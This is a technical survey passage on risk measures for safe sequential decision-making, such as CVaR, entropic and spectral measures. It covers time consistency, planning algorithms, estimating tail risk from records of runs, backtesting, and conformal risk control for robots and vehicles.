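A tree with non-negative costs and a limit of 22 shows how this can happen. A delivery robot is equally likely to be sent north or south. A northern trip always costs 20. A southern trip costs 40 with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise.

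- In the north, the CVaR is 20.
- In the south, the worst two thirds of outcomes are half 40s and half zeros, so the CVaR is also 20.
- At the start, the worst two thirds of all runs are the sixth that cost 40 and the half that cost 20, so the CVaR is (40/6 + 20/2)/(2/3) = 25.

Once the robot is in the south, the tail includes some free trips, which lower the tail's average. When the tail is calculated from the start, northern trips replace those free trips.

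Now give the robot a second southern route, a detour that always costs 22.

| Southern route | CVaR at the start | CVaR once in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble (40 or nothing) | 25 | 20 |
| Detour (always 22) | 21.5 | 22 |

At the start, the robot plans to take the detour, and the plan meets the limit of 22. If it is sent south and recalculates CVaR at the same level, it switches to the gamble. Its actual behaviour then has a CVaR of 25, which exceeds the limit, even though the robot calculated each time that it was within the limit.

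Majumdar and Pavone also want decisions to have a "local property", meaning that the best action should not depend on scenarios that can no longer occur. Static CVaR fails this requirement too. If northern trips cost nothing, the CVaR at the start is 10 for the gamble and 16.5 for the detour, so the gamble becomes the better plan. The best route in the south therefore depends on the cost of a northern trip that the robot isn't making.

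### What nesting does to the meaning of the limit

Nested CVaR resolves the disagreement. The gamble has a risk of 20 in both the north and the south, and therefore 20 at the start. A planner can also compute a nested measure backwards from the last step, as it would a mean. However, the resulting number is hard to interpret.

Suppose an accident that costs 100 happens only if a 5% event occurs in each of two steps. Its probability is 0.25%, so the static CVaR at 5% is 0.0025 × 100 / 0.05 = 5. The nested CVaR is calculated backward from the second step. If the first event has occurred, the accident has a 5% chance, so the CVaR at the second step is 100. The first step has a 5% chance of leading to that state, so the CVaR there is also 100. If the accident needed a third 5% event, the static CVaR would fall to 0.25 and the nested CVaR would still be 100.

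Static CVaR at 5% lets the adversary who changes the model's probabilities make a run up to 20 times as likely. Nested CVaR allows a factor of up to 20 at every step, so a run can become up to 400 times as likely over two steps and about ten trillion times as likely over ten.

A designer could loosen the level at each step to compensate, but no single per-step level reproduces the static limit. Over ten steps, a level of 74% caps the combined factor at 20. But if the only danger is a 5% chance of a cost of 100 in one step, the nested CVaR at that level is only 6.7, while the static CVaR at 5% is 100.

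Nesting can also be less cautious than a static measure. The gamble's nested value was 20, below its static value of 25. Nested VaR can understate risk far more. If a robot has an independent 4% chance of failure at each of 50 steps, its nested VaR at 5% is zero because no single step has a failure probability above 5%, yet the robot fails at least once in 87% of runs.

The nested value also depends on when information arrives. A policy that costs 100 when it fails, in 1% of runs, and nothing otherwise has a static CVaR of 20 at the 5% level. If a warning light comes on in 10% of runs, a tenth of those runs then fail, and the robot doesn't react to the light, the distribution of costs is unchanged, but the nested CVaR rises from 20 to 100. Nested CVaR is therefore not law invariant as a measure of total cost, and a regulator cannot calculate it from a record of each run's total cost.

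### Why the entropic measure is an exception

For the entropic measure, static and nested risk are the same. Let Z′ be the cost of everything after the first step. Averaging first over what follows the step and then over the step itself gives

$$E[e^{\theta(Z_1+Z')}] = E\big[e^{\theta Z_1}\,E_1[e^{\theta Z'}]\big] = E\big[e^{\theta(Z_1+\rho_{\theta,1}(Z'))}\big]$$

where E₁ and ρ_{θ,1} use what the robot knows after the first step. Taking logarithms and dividing by θ turns the left side into the static risk and the right side into the nested risk. In the two-step accident at θ = 0.05, the risk after the first event is 42.5. Treating that as a cost with a 5% chance gives 6.3 at the start, the same as the static calculation.

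Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that the entropic risk measures, counting the mean and the worst case as limits of the family, are essentially the only law-invariant measures that are time consistent. The theorem also assumes that the measure is monotone and translation invariant, and that it assigns a positive risk to any cost that is never negative and sometimes positive. It needs some technical conditions too, including a supply of fresh randomness at every step. A designer who wants CVaR therefore has to give up either time consistency, by using CVaR statically, or law invariance, by nesting it.

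Dynamic programming solves a sequential problem backwards, choosing the best action in each state given the best choices later on. In *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe (2026) proves that, among continuous objectives, this works only for exponential utilities, which lead to the entropic measure. This is true even if the algorithm keeps the whole distribution of future outcomes instead of one number. The result is for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

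One necessary condition, independence, requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed with the same third gamble. CVaR fails this condition in the delivery example, where the gamble beats the detour in the south but loses to it once both are mixed with northern trips. To get around the problem, Marthe proposes computing the best entropic policies over the full range of θ and using them to find approximate solutions for VaR and CVaR.

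Discounting complicates the recursion. If the future counts at a rate γ < 1 per step, the rule for rescaling costs gives

$$\rho_\theta(Z_0 + \gamma Z') = Z_0 + \gamma\,\rho_{\gamma\theta}(Z')$$

when the present cost Z₀ is known. The risk-aversion parameter must therefore shrink to θγᵗ by step t. With θ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.018 after 100 steps and 0.0003 after 500. The robot becomes almost indifferent to risk late in a run, and its best action depends on the time as well as the state.

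*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* instead keeps θ fixed and discounts the entropic risk at each step. The same rule for choosing actions is then optimal at every step, but the result is no longer the entropic risk of the total discounted cost. For a 1% chance of a cost of 100 at step ten, with γ = 0.9, θ = 0.05 and nothing known until that step, the entropic risk of the total discounted cost is 0.9, while the recursive risk is 6.3.

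The recursive version can also be very hard to learn. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the worst-case number of simulated transitions needed grows at least as fast as exp(θ/(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.99, that factor is about 150 for θ = 0.05 but more than 10²¹ for θ = 0.5. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, the corresponding factor for nested CVaR is only 1/α², where α is the tail level, or 400 at α = 5%.

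### Remembering the reserve

A robot can follow a static CVaR plan consistently if it remembers one extra number. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the lowest CVaR that any policy can achieve is

$$\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\min_{\pi} E[(Z-\eta)_+]\right\}$$

For a fixed reserve η, the inner problem is to minimise the expected overrun. The only difficulty is that the overrun depends on the whole run. Bäuerle and Ott solved this in 2011 by adding the unspent reserve y to the robot's state. y starts at η and falls by each cost incurred. With discounting, the robot also divides what is left by γ after each step. The original state and y together contain everything about the past that matters, so ordinary dynamic programming works. The planner then repeats the calculation for different values of η and keeps the best.

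In the delivery example, the best reserve is 20. A robot that reaches the south with 20 left compares an overrun of 2 on the detour with an average overrun of 6.7 on the gamble, so it keeps to the detour. The earlier reversal happened because the robot recalculated CVaR as if the run had just begun.

The policy behaves differently as the reserve runs down. While plenty is left, only outcomes that would exhaust it affect the robot's choices. Once it is gone, every further unit of cost adds one unit to the overrun, so the robot minimises its mean remaining cost and gives no extra weight to the tail.

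Each cost reduces all of a spectral measure's reserves by the same amount, so the robot only has to track its accumulated cost and, with discounting, the current discount factor.

### A shortcut that understates risk

The unspent reserve can take any value, which makes the enlarged problem expensive to solve. Another approach replaces it with a tail level, which always lies between 0 and 1. It starts from a correct formula by Pflug and Pichler. If the next state is s with probability p_s, then

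$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(Z \mid s)$$

where the weights ζ_s add up to 1 and none exceeds p_s/α. The tail level changes from state to state. For the gamble, the worst weights are 3/4 on the north and 1/4 on the south. The correct level in the south is therefore 1/3, not 2/3, and the formula gives 3/4 × 20 + 1/4 × 40 = 25.

In 2015, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* turned this formula into a planning algorithm that chooses the best action separately for each state and tail level. Many later papers adopted it, and one applied it to automated driving. Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the algorithm can miss the best policy no matter how finely it divides the tail levels. The formula holds for a fixed policy, where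 the adversary picks the weights after seeing the policy. The algorithm reverses this order and lets the policy respond to the weights, which a real robot's policy cannot do.

Their counterexample has two equally likely states and a tail level of 50%. With 100 added to every cost to avoid negative numbers, it is as follows:

- In the first state, the robot can accept a certain cost of 100 or a gamble that costs 150 with probability 40% and nothing otherwise.
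- In the second state, the cost is always 90.

The certain cost gives a CVaR of 100 and the gamble gives 114, so the lowest achievable CVaR is 100. The algorithm returns 96. With a limit of 98, it would classify the problem as solvable although no policy meets the limit. The algorithm can underestimate the lowest CVaR, which is dangerous for a safety limit, but it can't overestimate it, because letting the policy move second never raises the CVaR.

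A similar decomposition for EVaR fails even for a fixed policy, and it also understates the risk. Hau and colleagues give a formula that correctly evaluates a fixed policy under EVaR, but it has the same flaw as the CVaR version when used to find the best policy.

For VaR, the decomposition is valid for both purposes. The planner divides the permitted failure probability α among the possible next states and looks for the division that gives the lowest threshold:

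$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\zeta}\max_s \mathrm{VaR}_{\zeta_s}(Z \mid s) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_s p_s\zeta_s \le \alpha$$

The division and the policy are both chosen to minimize the cost, so the order in which they are chosen doesn't matter. If α = 5% and the chance of a storm is 10%, one permitted division of α lets the robot fail in half of all storms but never in good weather.

None of these errors affects methods that track accumulated cost.

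### Algorithms for static CVaR and spectral measures

Bäuerle and Ott's method is correct but awkward for learning. The overrun appears only at the end of a run, so the learner gets no feedback before then. In infinite-horizon discounted problems, the standard update also has a useless solution in which every value is zero, unless the learner restricts its estimates to a particular class of functions.

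*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga et al., 2026) removes both problems by penalizing each step by the amount it adds to the overrun. With a reserve of 20 and two steps that cost 15 each, the penalty is 0 for the first step and 10 for the second. Ignoring discounting, the penalties add up to the final overrun, so the best policy is the same. The update converges to the right answer from any bounded starting estimate, and a single computation covers every tail level.

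Feedback is less frequent than the paper's description of a dense signal suggests. When costs are never negative, each charge is zero until the reserve runs out. The best reserve is the policy's VaR, so at α = 5%, at least 95% of the policy's runs produce no charge. The learning algorithm partly compensates by using every observed step to update its estimates for all reserves, including small ones that run out early.

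Muni and colleagues round the reserve to a grid and prove that the resulting error in CVaR is at most γ/((1 − γ)α) times the grid spacing. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, that is 1,980 times the spacing, so a useful guarantee needs a very fine grid. They tested the method on a small grid world where each move carries a penalty of 1 and entering a crater carries a penalty of 10. With 5,000 grid points for the reserve, the robot took a longer route and entered fewer craters as α fell. Learning from samples gave almost the same results as planning with a known model, except around α = 0.5 to 0.6, where the preferred route changes. They haven't tested the method with neural networks.

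*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) uses neural networks. Its algorithm alternates between using the predicted distribution of total returns to set the weight on each possible total and improving the policy with those weights fixed. With finitely many states and actions, the objective never gets worse from one round to the next, but the proof for the full procedure doesn't guarantee the best policy overall. The algorithm of Kim and colleagues has that guarantee in finite problems.

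The experiments compare this method with a common practice in which the learner predicts the distribution of future returns and picks the action with the best CVaR at each step. Lim and Malik had already shown that this practice optimises neither the static nor the nested measure. The table gives the average return over the worst 20% of episodes on three simulated robots with random penalties, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. "Offline" means the learner had only a fixed set of recorded data. The per-step column gives the better result where the paper tested two such methods.

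| Task | Static measure | Same algorithm without it | Per-step measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 93 | 76 | 70 |
| Hopper | 99 | 95 | 47 |
| Walker2D | 94 | 67 | 27 |
| HalfCheetah, offline | 39 | 43 | 19 |
| Hopper, offline | 43 | 57 | 27 |
| Walker2D, offline | 82 | 70 | 6 |

The wide gap between the first and last columns is weak evidence for static measures, because the per-step methods build on different algorithms. On Hopper, the per-step method scored 47, but its underlying algorithm scored only 53 with no risk measure. The middle column is a fairer comparison. Against it, the static measure did better in all three online tasks, though only slightly on Hopper, and in one of the three offline tasks. On offline Hopper, it lowered even the tail return it was meant to raise, possibly because a fixed dataset contains too few bad outcomes to estimate the tail well. Each result uses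 five random seeds, and several of these differences are within the variation between seeds. All the tests maximise a risk-adjusted return, and none enforces a separate safety limit.

### Interpretable limits or consistent replanning

Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting a spectral measure for sequential tasks, but they concede that the nested value is harder to interpret and ask whether this tradeoff can be avoided. Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem shows that it cannot, at least for a law-invariant measure outside the entropic family.

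The static limit is usually the better one for a regulator to write down. An outsider can understand "The worst 5% of runs must cost no more than 25 on average", and this limit does not change when someone adds a warning light. The robot then has to carry its unused reserve through the run without restarting the calculation halfway.

The strongest reason to prefer a nested limit is that a static one can let a robot enter very dangerous states, as long as it does so rarely. The two-step accident has a static CVaR of 5 and would pass a limit of 10. But once the first event has occurred, anyone nearby faces a one-in-twenty chance of the accident, however unlikely that event was. Nested CVaR would reject the policy. A nested limit is easier to defend if every state has to be acceptable to the people in it, or if operation has no natural beginning and end, although its budget no longer corresponds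 to the average loss in the worst runs.

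## Estimating the measure and checking the limit from data

A risk limit applies to the true, unknown distribution of costs, but an inspector must judge whether the limit holds from a record of runs alone. The measures that respond most strongly to rare catastrophes are the hardest to estimate, because they depend on outcomes that the record may contain only once or twice, or not at all.

### What a record of runs can show

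If a policy's failure probability is p, the chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is still about 0.3%. Lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 such runs.

A record without failures does not show how bad a failure would be. Policy C, which costs 10,000 in one run out of 10,000 and nothing otherwise, has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. The estimates of VaR, CVaR, the entropic risk and every spectral risk are then all zero. If at least one run fails, the estimate of CVaR at α = 1% is at least 1,000, which is ten times the true value.

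Even when failures are more common, the tail estimate depends on very few runs. With 1,000 runs and α = 1%, the CVaR estimate is the average of the ten highest costs. Suppose each run costs M with probability 0.65% and nothing otherwise. The true CVaR is then 0.65M, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.23M.

The estimate also tends to be too low. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula uses the reserve η that gives the lowest total for the recorded runs, which is usually not the best reserve for the true distribution. Take 20 runs of policy A, which has a cost of 20 in 5% of runs. At α = 5%, the CVaR estimate is the highest recorded cost, so it is 20 if the record contains a failure and zero if it doesn't. On average the estimate is 12.8, but the true CVaR is 20. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls the estimate unbiased, but that is true only if η is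 set to the best value for the true distribution before anyone sees the data.

### Confidence bounds and their tail assumptions

| Measure | What the estimate depends on | What an upper confidence bound requires |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | how many runs exceed a threshold | independent runs |
| CVaR | the average of the worst αn runs | also a maximum cost or a known limit on the tail |
| Spectral | ranked costs and their weights | the same as CVaR, and usually a largest weight |
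| Entropic | mostly the few highest costs | also a maximum cost or a known, very light tail |

VaR is the easiest to bound. Each run has at least a 1% chance of a cost at or above the VaR at α = 1%, so there is a 97% chance that at least five of 1,000 runs reach it. The fifth-highest cost is therefore a 97% upper confidence bound for VaR, whatever the distribution. With fewer than 299 runs, even the highest recorded cost is not a 95% upper confidence bound.

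*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) proves a general interval for VaR that also needs no assumption about the tail. The interval is simple but loose. At α = 1% and 95% confidence, its upper end is infinite until the record contains about 74,000 runs.

No finite upper bound on CVaR computed from data alone is valid for every distribution. Suppose someone adds a failure to a policy that occurs with probability 1/(100n) per run. A record of n runs has a 99% chance of missing it, yet the true CVaR can rise by any amount, depending on the failure's cost. To bound CVaR, the inspector therefore has to assume something about costs that have not occurred.

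The simplest assumption is that the cost cannot exceed some maximum M. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure probability is at most about 0.3%, so CVaR at α = 1% is at most 0.3M.

Another option is to assume a light tail. Under this assumption, Kolla and colleagues prove a bound only on how far the CVaR estimate can exceed the true CVaR, but a safety inspector needs to know how far the true CVaR can exceed the estimate. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019) later bounded the error in both directions in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*. For a small error ε, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/(αε)². The bound contains constants that depend on the unknown distribution, so it shows how quickly the estimate improves but doesn't give a number that an inspector could put on a certificate.

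For heavier tails, Prashanth and colleagues assume a known bound u on the mean of |Z|ᵖ, for some p between 1 and 2. Halving the error takes four times as many runs when p = 2, eight times as many when p = 1.5, and 64 times as many when p = 1.2.

The estimator for this case ignores the cost of run i if it exceeds (ui/ln(1/δ))^(1/p), where δ is the permitted chance of error. This is awkward for safety because the rule can discard the failures, and the estimate depends on the order of the runs. For example, policy B costs 100 in 1% of runs and nothing otherwise, so the mean of Z² is 100. With u just above 100, p = 2 and δ = 5%, the rule would discard any failure in the first 299 runs.

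*Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures* (Pandey, Prashanth and Bhat, 2019) gives error bounds for estimates of spectral measures when costs have a maximum or follow a normal or exponential distribution. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the largest weight, and the bounds don't cover weight curves with no maximum, such as Wang's. In the paper's traffic simulation, an algorithm had 1,000 trips to find which of five routes had the lowest spectral risk of delay. The best route's risk was about 4% lower than the next best route's, and the algorithm chose the best route 91% of the time. Ranking policies whose risks are this close can therefore take many runs, even when the weights are moderate.

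### Why the sample entropic risk is too low

The usual estimate of the entropic risk replaces the expected value with an average over the recorded costs z₁, …, zₙ:

$$\hat\rho_\theta = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(\theta z_i)\right)$$

The sample average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average. The logarithm flattens as its argument grows, so a record with too few failures lowers the estimate by more than a record with too many raises it. The table shows the effect for 100 runs of policy B.

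| | θ = 0.05 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True entropic risk | 18.1 | 54.0 |
| Average estimate from 100 runs | 14.6 | 36.4 |

In 37% of such records, there is no failure and the estimate is zero.

The problem can persist with much more data. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) considers an insurer whose losses follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.4. At θ = 2, the true entropic risk is 3.27, but the usual estimate is still well below that with 500 samples. The exponentials vary so much that estimating their mean with a typical error of 10% would take about 20 billion samples.

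Sadana and colleagues correct the estimate by simulating the error:

1. Fit a distribution to the recorded costs and calculate its entropic risk exactly.
2. Draw n simulated costs from it, compute the usual estimate, and repeat this many times.
3. Take the median gap between the exact value and the simulated estimates, and add it to the estimate from the real data.

If the first step uses a standard maximum-likelihood fit, the fitted distribution matches most of the costs but not the tail, so the correction is too small. Sadana and colleagues therefore propose two other ways to fit a mixture of normal distributions. One splits the record into groups, computes the entropic risk of each, and adjusts the mixture until simulated groups give similar values. In their example, as the record grew, this correction shrank at about the same rate as the true error. The other method matches the highest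 cost in each group and tends to overestimate the risk, which is better than underestimating it for a safety limit.

They compared the methods on three projects of increasing risk, with θ = 3 and 10,000 samples per record. The standard estimators were far too low for the two riskier projects. One standard estimator, leave-one-out cross-validation, was too high on average but too low in more than 75% of records, because a few enormous estimates pulled up the average. An inspector who sees only one record should therefore consider how often an estimator is too low, as well as its average.

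The test favoured the new methods because the true distribution was itself a mixture of normals. The theory also requires a lighter tail than is needed for the entropic risk to be finite. For an exponential cost with a mean of 10, the risk is finite when θ is below 0.1, but the theory applies only when θ is below 0.05. A more serious problem for safety is that the correction does not help when a record contains no failures, because a distribution fitted to costs that are all zero predicts only zero costs.

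Choosing a policy on the same data used to estimate its risk adds another error for every measure. If a designer tests many policies and keeps the one with the lowest estimated risk, that estimate is probably too low. In an insurance example, Sadana and colleagues found that tuning a decision with uncorrected estimates led to significantly higher risk on new data.

*Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) bounds the average size of the estimation error for a family of risk measures that includes the entropic one. Its estimate converged quickly in a test with normally distributed losses, but risk is much harder to estimate when it comes from rare catastrophes.

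### How much one run should matter

Suppose a record of policy B has ten failures in 1,000 runs, and someone adds one more run with a recorded cost of a million. At α = 5%, the estimated VaR stays at zero. The mean rises from 1 to about 1,000, CVaR rises from 20 to about 20,000, and the entropic risk at θ = 0.05 rises to about 999,860. VaR is the only sensible estimate of the four if the extra entry is a sensor fault, but also the only one that does not reflect the entry if it is a real crash.

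Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, proved that a risk measure built from quantiles cannot be both coherent and robust. They call an estimator robust if a small change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates. Moving a tiny share of probability to an enormous cost counts as a small change. A weighted average of quantiles is robust only if it gives no weight to the most extreme outcomes. A spectral measure cannot meet this condition because its weights never fall as outcomes get worse. VaR is robust at levels where the quantiles don't jump, but it is not coherent.

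The exception for jumps matters when harm is all-or-nothing. Policy A fails in exactly 5% of runs, so at α = 5% the estimated VaR is zero if 50 of 1,000 recorded runs fail, but 20 if 51 fail.

One proposed way to restore robustness is to average VaR over a range of tail levels that leaves out the very worst outcomes. But this ignores the largest losses, which defeats the purpose of replacing VaR with CVaR.

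Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2014) replied in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* that this definition of robustness is unsuitable for measuring risk, because a measure that barely reacts to changes in the extreme tail misses the risk there. They propose a graded index of robustness that reflects the trade-off with sensitivity to the tail. Under this index, CVaR is less robust than VaR rather than simply "not robust".

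A safety limit should use a risk measure that responds to a single very bad run, because that run may be a real warning. It may also be a data error, but the operator can investigate a recorded cost of a million before computing the measure. That is safer than choosing a measure that would discard the entry without anyone looking at it.

### Scoring and testing forecasts after deployment

Once a system is in service, the operator can compare earlier risk forecasts with actual costs. If two teams made different forecasts, a scoring rule gives each a penalty S(x, z) that depends on the forecast x and the actual cost z, and the team with the lower average penalty wins. A risk measure is elicitable if there is a scoring rule for which its true value alone has the lowest expected penalty. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* explains that this also gives a forecaster a reason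 to report honestly.

VaR and the entropic measure are both elicitable, with the following rules:

$$S_{\mathrm{VaR}}(x,z) = \alpha x + (z-x)_+, \qquad S_{\theta}(x,z) = x + \frac{1}{\theta}\exp(\theta(z-x))$$

The rule for VaR is α times the expression inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.

CVaR is not elicitable on its own. Suppose a scoring rule gives a forecast of 10 the lowest expected penalty for each of two policies. If a robot flips a coin before each run to choose between them, each forecast's expected penalty is the average of its expected penalties under the two policies, so 10 is still the best forecast. But in the earlier example of such a robot, each policy had a CVaR of 10 and the robot's own CVaR was 14.5. No scoring rule can therefore make the true CVaR the best forecast in all three cases.

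Fissler and Ziegel solved the problem by scoring CVaR together with VaR. For positive CVaR forecasts, one suitable rule is

$$S(v,c,z) = \ln c + \frac{1}{c}\left(v + \frac{(z-v)_+}{\alpha}\right)$$

where v is the forecast of VaR and c is the forecast of CVaR. The expected value of the bracket is lowest when v is the true VaR, and it then equals the true CVaR. The expression ln c + m/c is lowest at c = m, so the best c is the true CVaR.

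For example, one team correctly forecasts that policy B has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 20 at α = 5%, while another forecasts a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 10. Over 1,000 runs, the correct team has the better average score if there are at least seven failures, which happens 87% of the time. Over 100 runs, it scores better only 63% of the time.

A spectral measure made from finitely many CVaRs is also elicitable if the forecaster reports several quantities together. No spectral measure except the mean is elicitable on its own. Expectiles, which are coherent measures outside the spectral family, are elicitable on their own.

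Some authors concluded that CVaR could not be backtested, meaning that nobody could check it against outcomes. Acerbi and Székely (2014) replied in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* that elicitability matters for ranking rival forecasts, while a regulator usually needs to test a single one. One of their tests adds up the costs that exceeded the forecast VaR and compares the total with what the CVaR forecast implies:

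$$T = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{z_i > \mathrm{VaR}} \frac{z_i}{\mathrm{CVaR}}$$

For continuous costs, or when VaR is zero, T averages 1 if the forecasts are right. A value well above 1 means the forecasts were too low.

The test needs more than the CVaR forecast, because the rest of the distribution determines how much T varies by chance. Suppose the forecast CVaR at 5% is 20 and 1,000 runs have a total cost of 1,800, so T is 1.8. If the forecaster expected costs like B's, this means 18 failures instead of the expected 10, an excess of 2.5 standard deviations. If the forecaster expected costs like A's, it means 90 failures instead of the expected 50, an excess of 5.8 standard deviations.

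Banking rules avoid some of this difficulty by setting capital with CVaR but testing banks' models mainly by counting how often losses exceed VaR. Counting is simple but, like VaR itself, ignores how large those losses are, so a safety regulator should also record the size of each one.

### Conformal spectral risk control

Instead of estimating the risk and then adding a margin for error, a designer can use recorded data to choose a sufficiently cautious setting directly. Conformal risk control does this for the mean. Let λ be a safety setting, such as the width of a buffer around obstacles, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss in recorded case i. If B is the largest possible loss and d is the limit, the method picks the smallest λ for which

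$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda) + B\right) \le d$$

Adding the extra B amounts to assuming that the next case has the worst possible loss. The expected loss in the next case is then at most d for any distribution. The guarantee requires the recorded cases and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The loss must also never rise as λ becomes more cautious. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) adds that the most cautious setting has to meet the limit in every case, since the method falls back on it when no other setting passes.

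Eom and Ersal extend the method to spectral measures by writing the measure as a weighted mean. For a continuous cost with distribution function F,

$$\rho_\varphi(Z) = E\left[Z\,\varphi(F(Z))\right]$$

so each cost gets the weight that belongs to its rank. They use this to keep a simulated car away from obstacles whose positions it predicts imperfectly:

1. Collect cases that record both the predicted and the actual position of an obstacle. Use 1,000 for calibration and a separate 100 to estimate F.
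2. Define the loss as the distance between the two positions minus the buffer λ.
3. Give each calibration loss a weight wᵢ according to its estimated rank.
4. Add an imaginary case with the largest possible loss B and the largest weight w_max, and increase λ until the weighted average is within the limit:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i(\lambda) + w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \le d$$

5. Make the controller stay at least λ further from each predicted obstacle.

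If the weights have no maximum, as with Wang's, the method caps them near the worst outcome and lowers the limit to compensate.

With a limit of zero, the buffer is a cautious estimate of the spectral risk of the prediction error. For CVaR, the imaginary case adds about B/(αn) to that estimate. Eom and Ersal use B = 5 metres, n = 1,000 and a tail level of α = 10%, so the addition is about 5 centimetres. At α = 1% it would be 50 centimetres, and at α = 0.1% it would be 5 metres, as large as the worst possible error. The method relies on B instead of an assumption about the shape of the tail, so the addition grows as the number of recorded cases in the tail falls.

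The proof uses the true F, but the algorithm uses an estimate, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the algorithm. In simulations run to check this gap, the risk on test data stayed within the limit, and estimating F from 1,000 cases instead of 100 made no meaningful difference.

In the main experiment, an obstacle moved towards the car and the prediction was wrong by half a metre in each direction. Over 1,000 simulations, a controller that estimated CVaR from 100 samples of the predicted path violated the risk constraint in 52.9% of runs and avoided the obstacle in 67.5%. The new method violated the constraint in 6.0% of runs and avoided the obstacle in all of them. It also took half the computing time, because the calibration happens in advance.

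The size of the improvement is weak evidence about spectral measures, because the older controller had only the biased predictions, while the new one had 1,000 cases that revealed the bias. Any method that used those cases to correct the predictions would probably have produced a large improvement too.

The guarantee holds on average over all obstacle paths, not for each one, so the remaining 6% of violations do not contradict it. A car could meet the limit overall and still be too close to obstacles that approach from one direction. *ReCIRC* (2026) tries to narrow this gap for limits on the mean. It always keeps the overall guarantee, and it comes close to the limit in each kind of situation if its risk estimates there are accurate.

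Among other conformal methods, *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls CVaR directly and has the same requirements: exchangeable cases and a loss that never rises with caution. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) warns that an earlier method for distortion measures, by Chen and colleagues, is guaranteed only as the sample size approaches infinity, so it may fail with small samples.

Learned policies often break the second requirement. A slower robot may hit fewer people but block an emergency exit for longer, so slowing it down may not reduce the total loss. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that if the designer chooses among m settings for such a loss, the mean loss can exceed the limit by on the order of √(ln m/n). Changing the policy also changes the situations the robot meets, so old records may no longer be representative.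 *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses this by using data from a policy already known to be safe and controlling how the new policy distributes its actions.

### Failures missing from both the model and the data

If a kind of failure is missing from both the model and the data, no risk measure computed from the estimated distribution can reveal it. A smaller α, a larger θ or a steeper weight curve only gives more emphasis to outcomes already in that distribution, so the inspector has to add information from another source.

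Extreme-value models extend the tail beyond the highest recorded cost. They fit a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the costs above a high threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs cost more than 10, and the amount y by which they exceed it follows

$$P(Z > 10 + y \mid Z > 10) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{5}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The shape parameter ξ determines how heavy the tail is, and ξ = 0 means an exponential tail. The table shows extrapolations to the worst one in 10,000 runs.

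| ξ | VaR at 0.01% | CVaR at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 71 |
| 0.3 | 126 | 182 |

With 100 costs above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is a little over 0.1, so the data can't reliably distinguish the last two rows. The model also assumes that the worst costs come from the same process as the moderate ones. For example, records of scraped kerbs may help estimate the harm from harder collisions, but not from a battery fire, which comes from a different process.

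Another approach is to require the limit to hold for every distribution in a set around the data. Sadana and colleagues point out that the usual set, based on relative entropy, only changes the probabilities of recorded outcomes, so it can't include new ones. Broader sets that allow new outcomes can make the entropic risk infinite when costs have no upper limit. Sadana and colleagues instead let every recorded scenario shift by at most a fixed distance, which keeps the risk finite. This covers an obstacle a metre closer than any in the record, but not a kind of accident that resembles nothing in the data.

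A designer with several plausible models can also apply a risk measure across them. Suppose a crash costs 10,000, and the designer is 90% sure that its probability is 0.01% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1%. The expected cost is 1 under the first model and 100 under the second. Its average across the models is 10.9, while its CVaR across them at α = 10% is 100. Limiting the CVaR protects against trusting the wrong model.

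This is harder when the robot makes many decisions. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) prove that ordinary dynamic programming works across uncertain models for only three of the law-invariant measures that satisfy their conditions: the mean, the worst case and the best case. A designer who wants CVaR across models has to add information to the robot's state, search for a policy directly, or use a nested measure.

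Of these methods, only stress tests deliberately look for new kinds of failure. Engineers disable a sensor, flood a road in a simulator or feed the robot misleading instructions, and then measure how bad the outcome is. Stress tests don't measure how often such failures would happen, so they complement a long record of clean runs.

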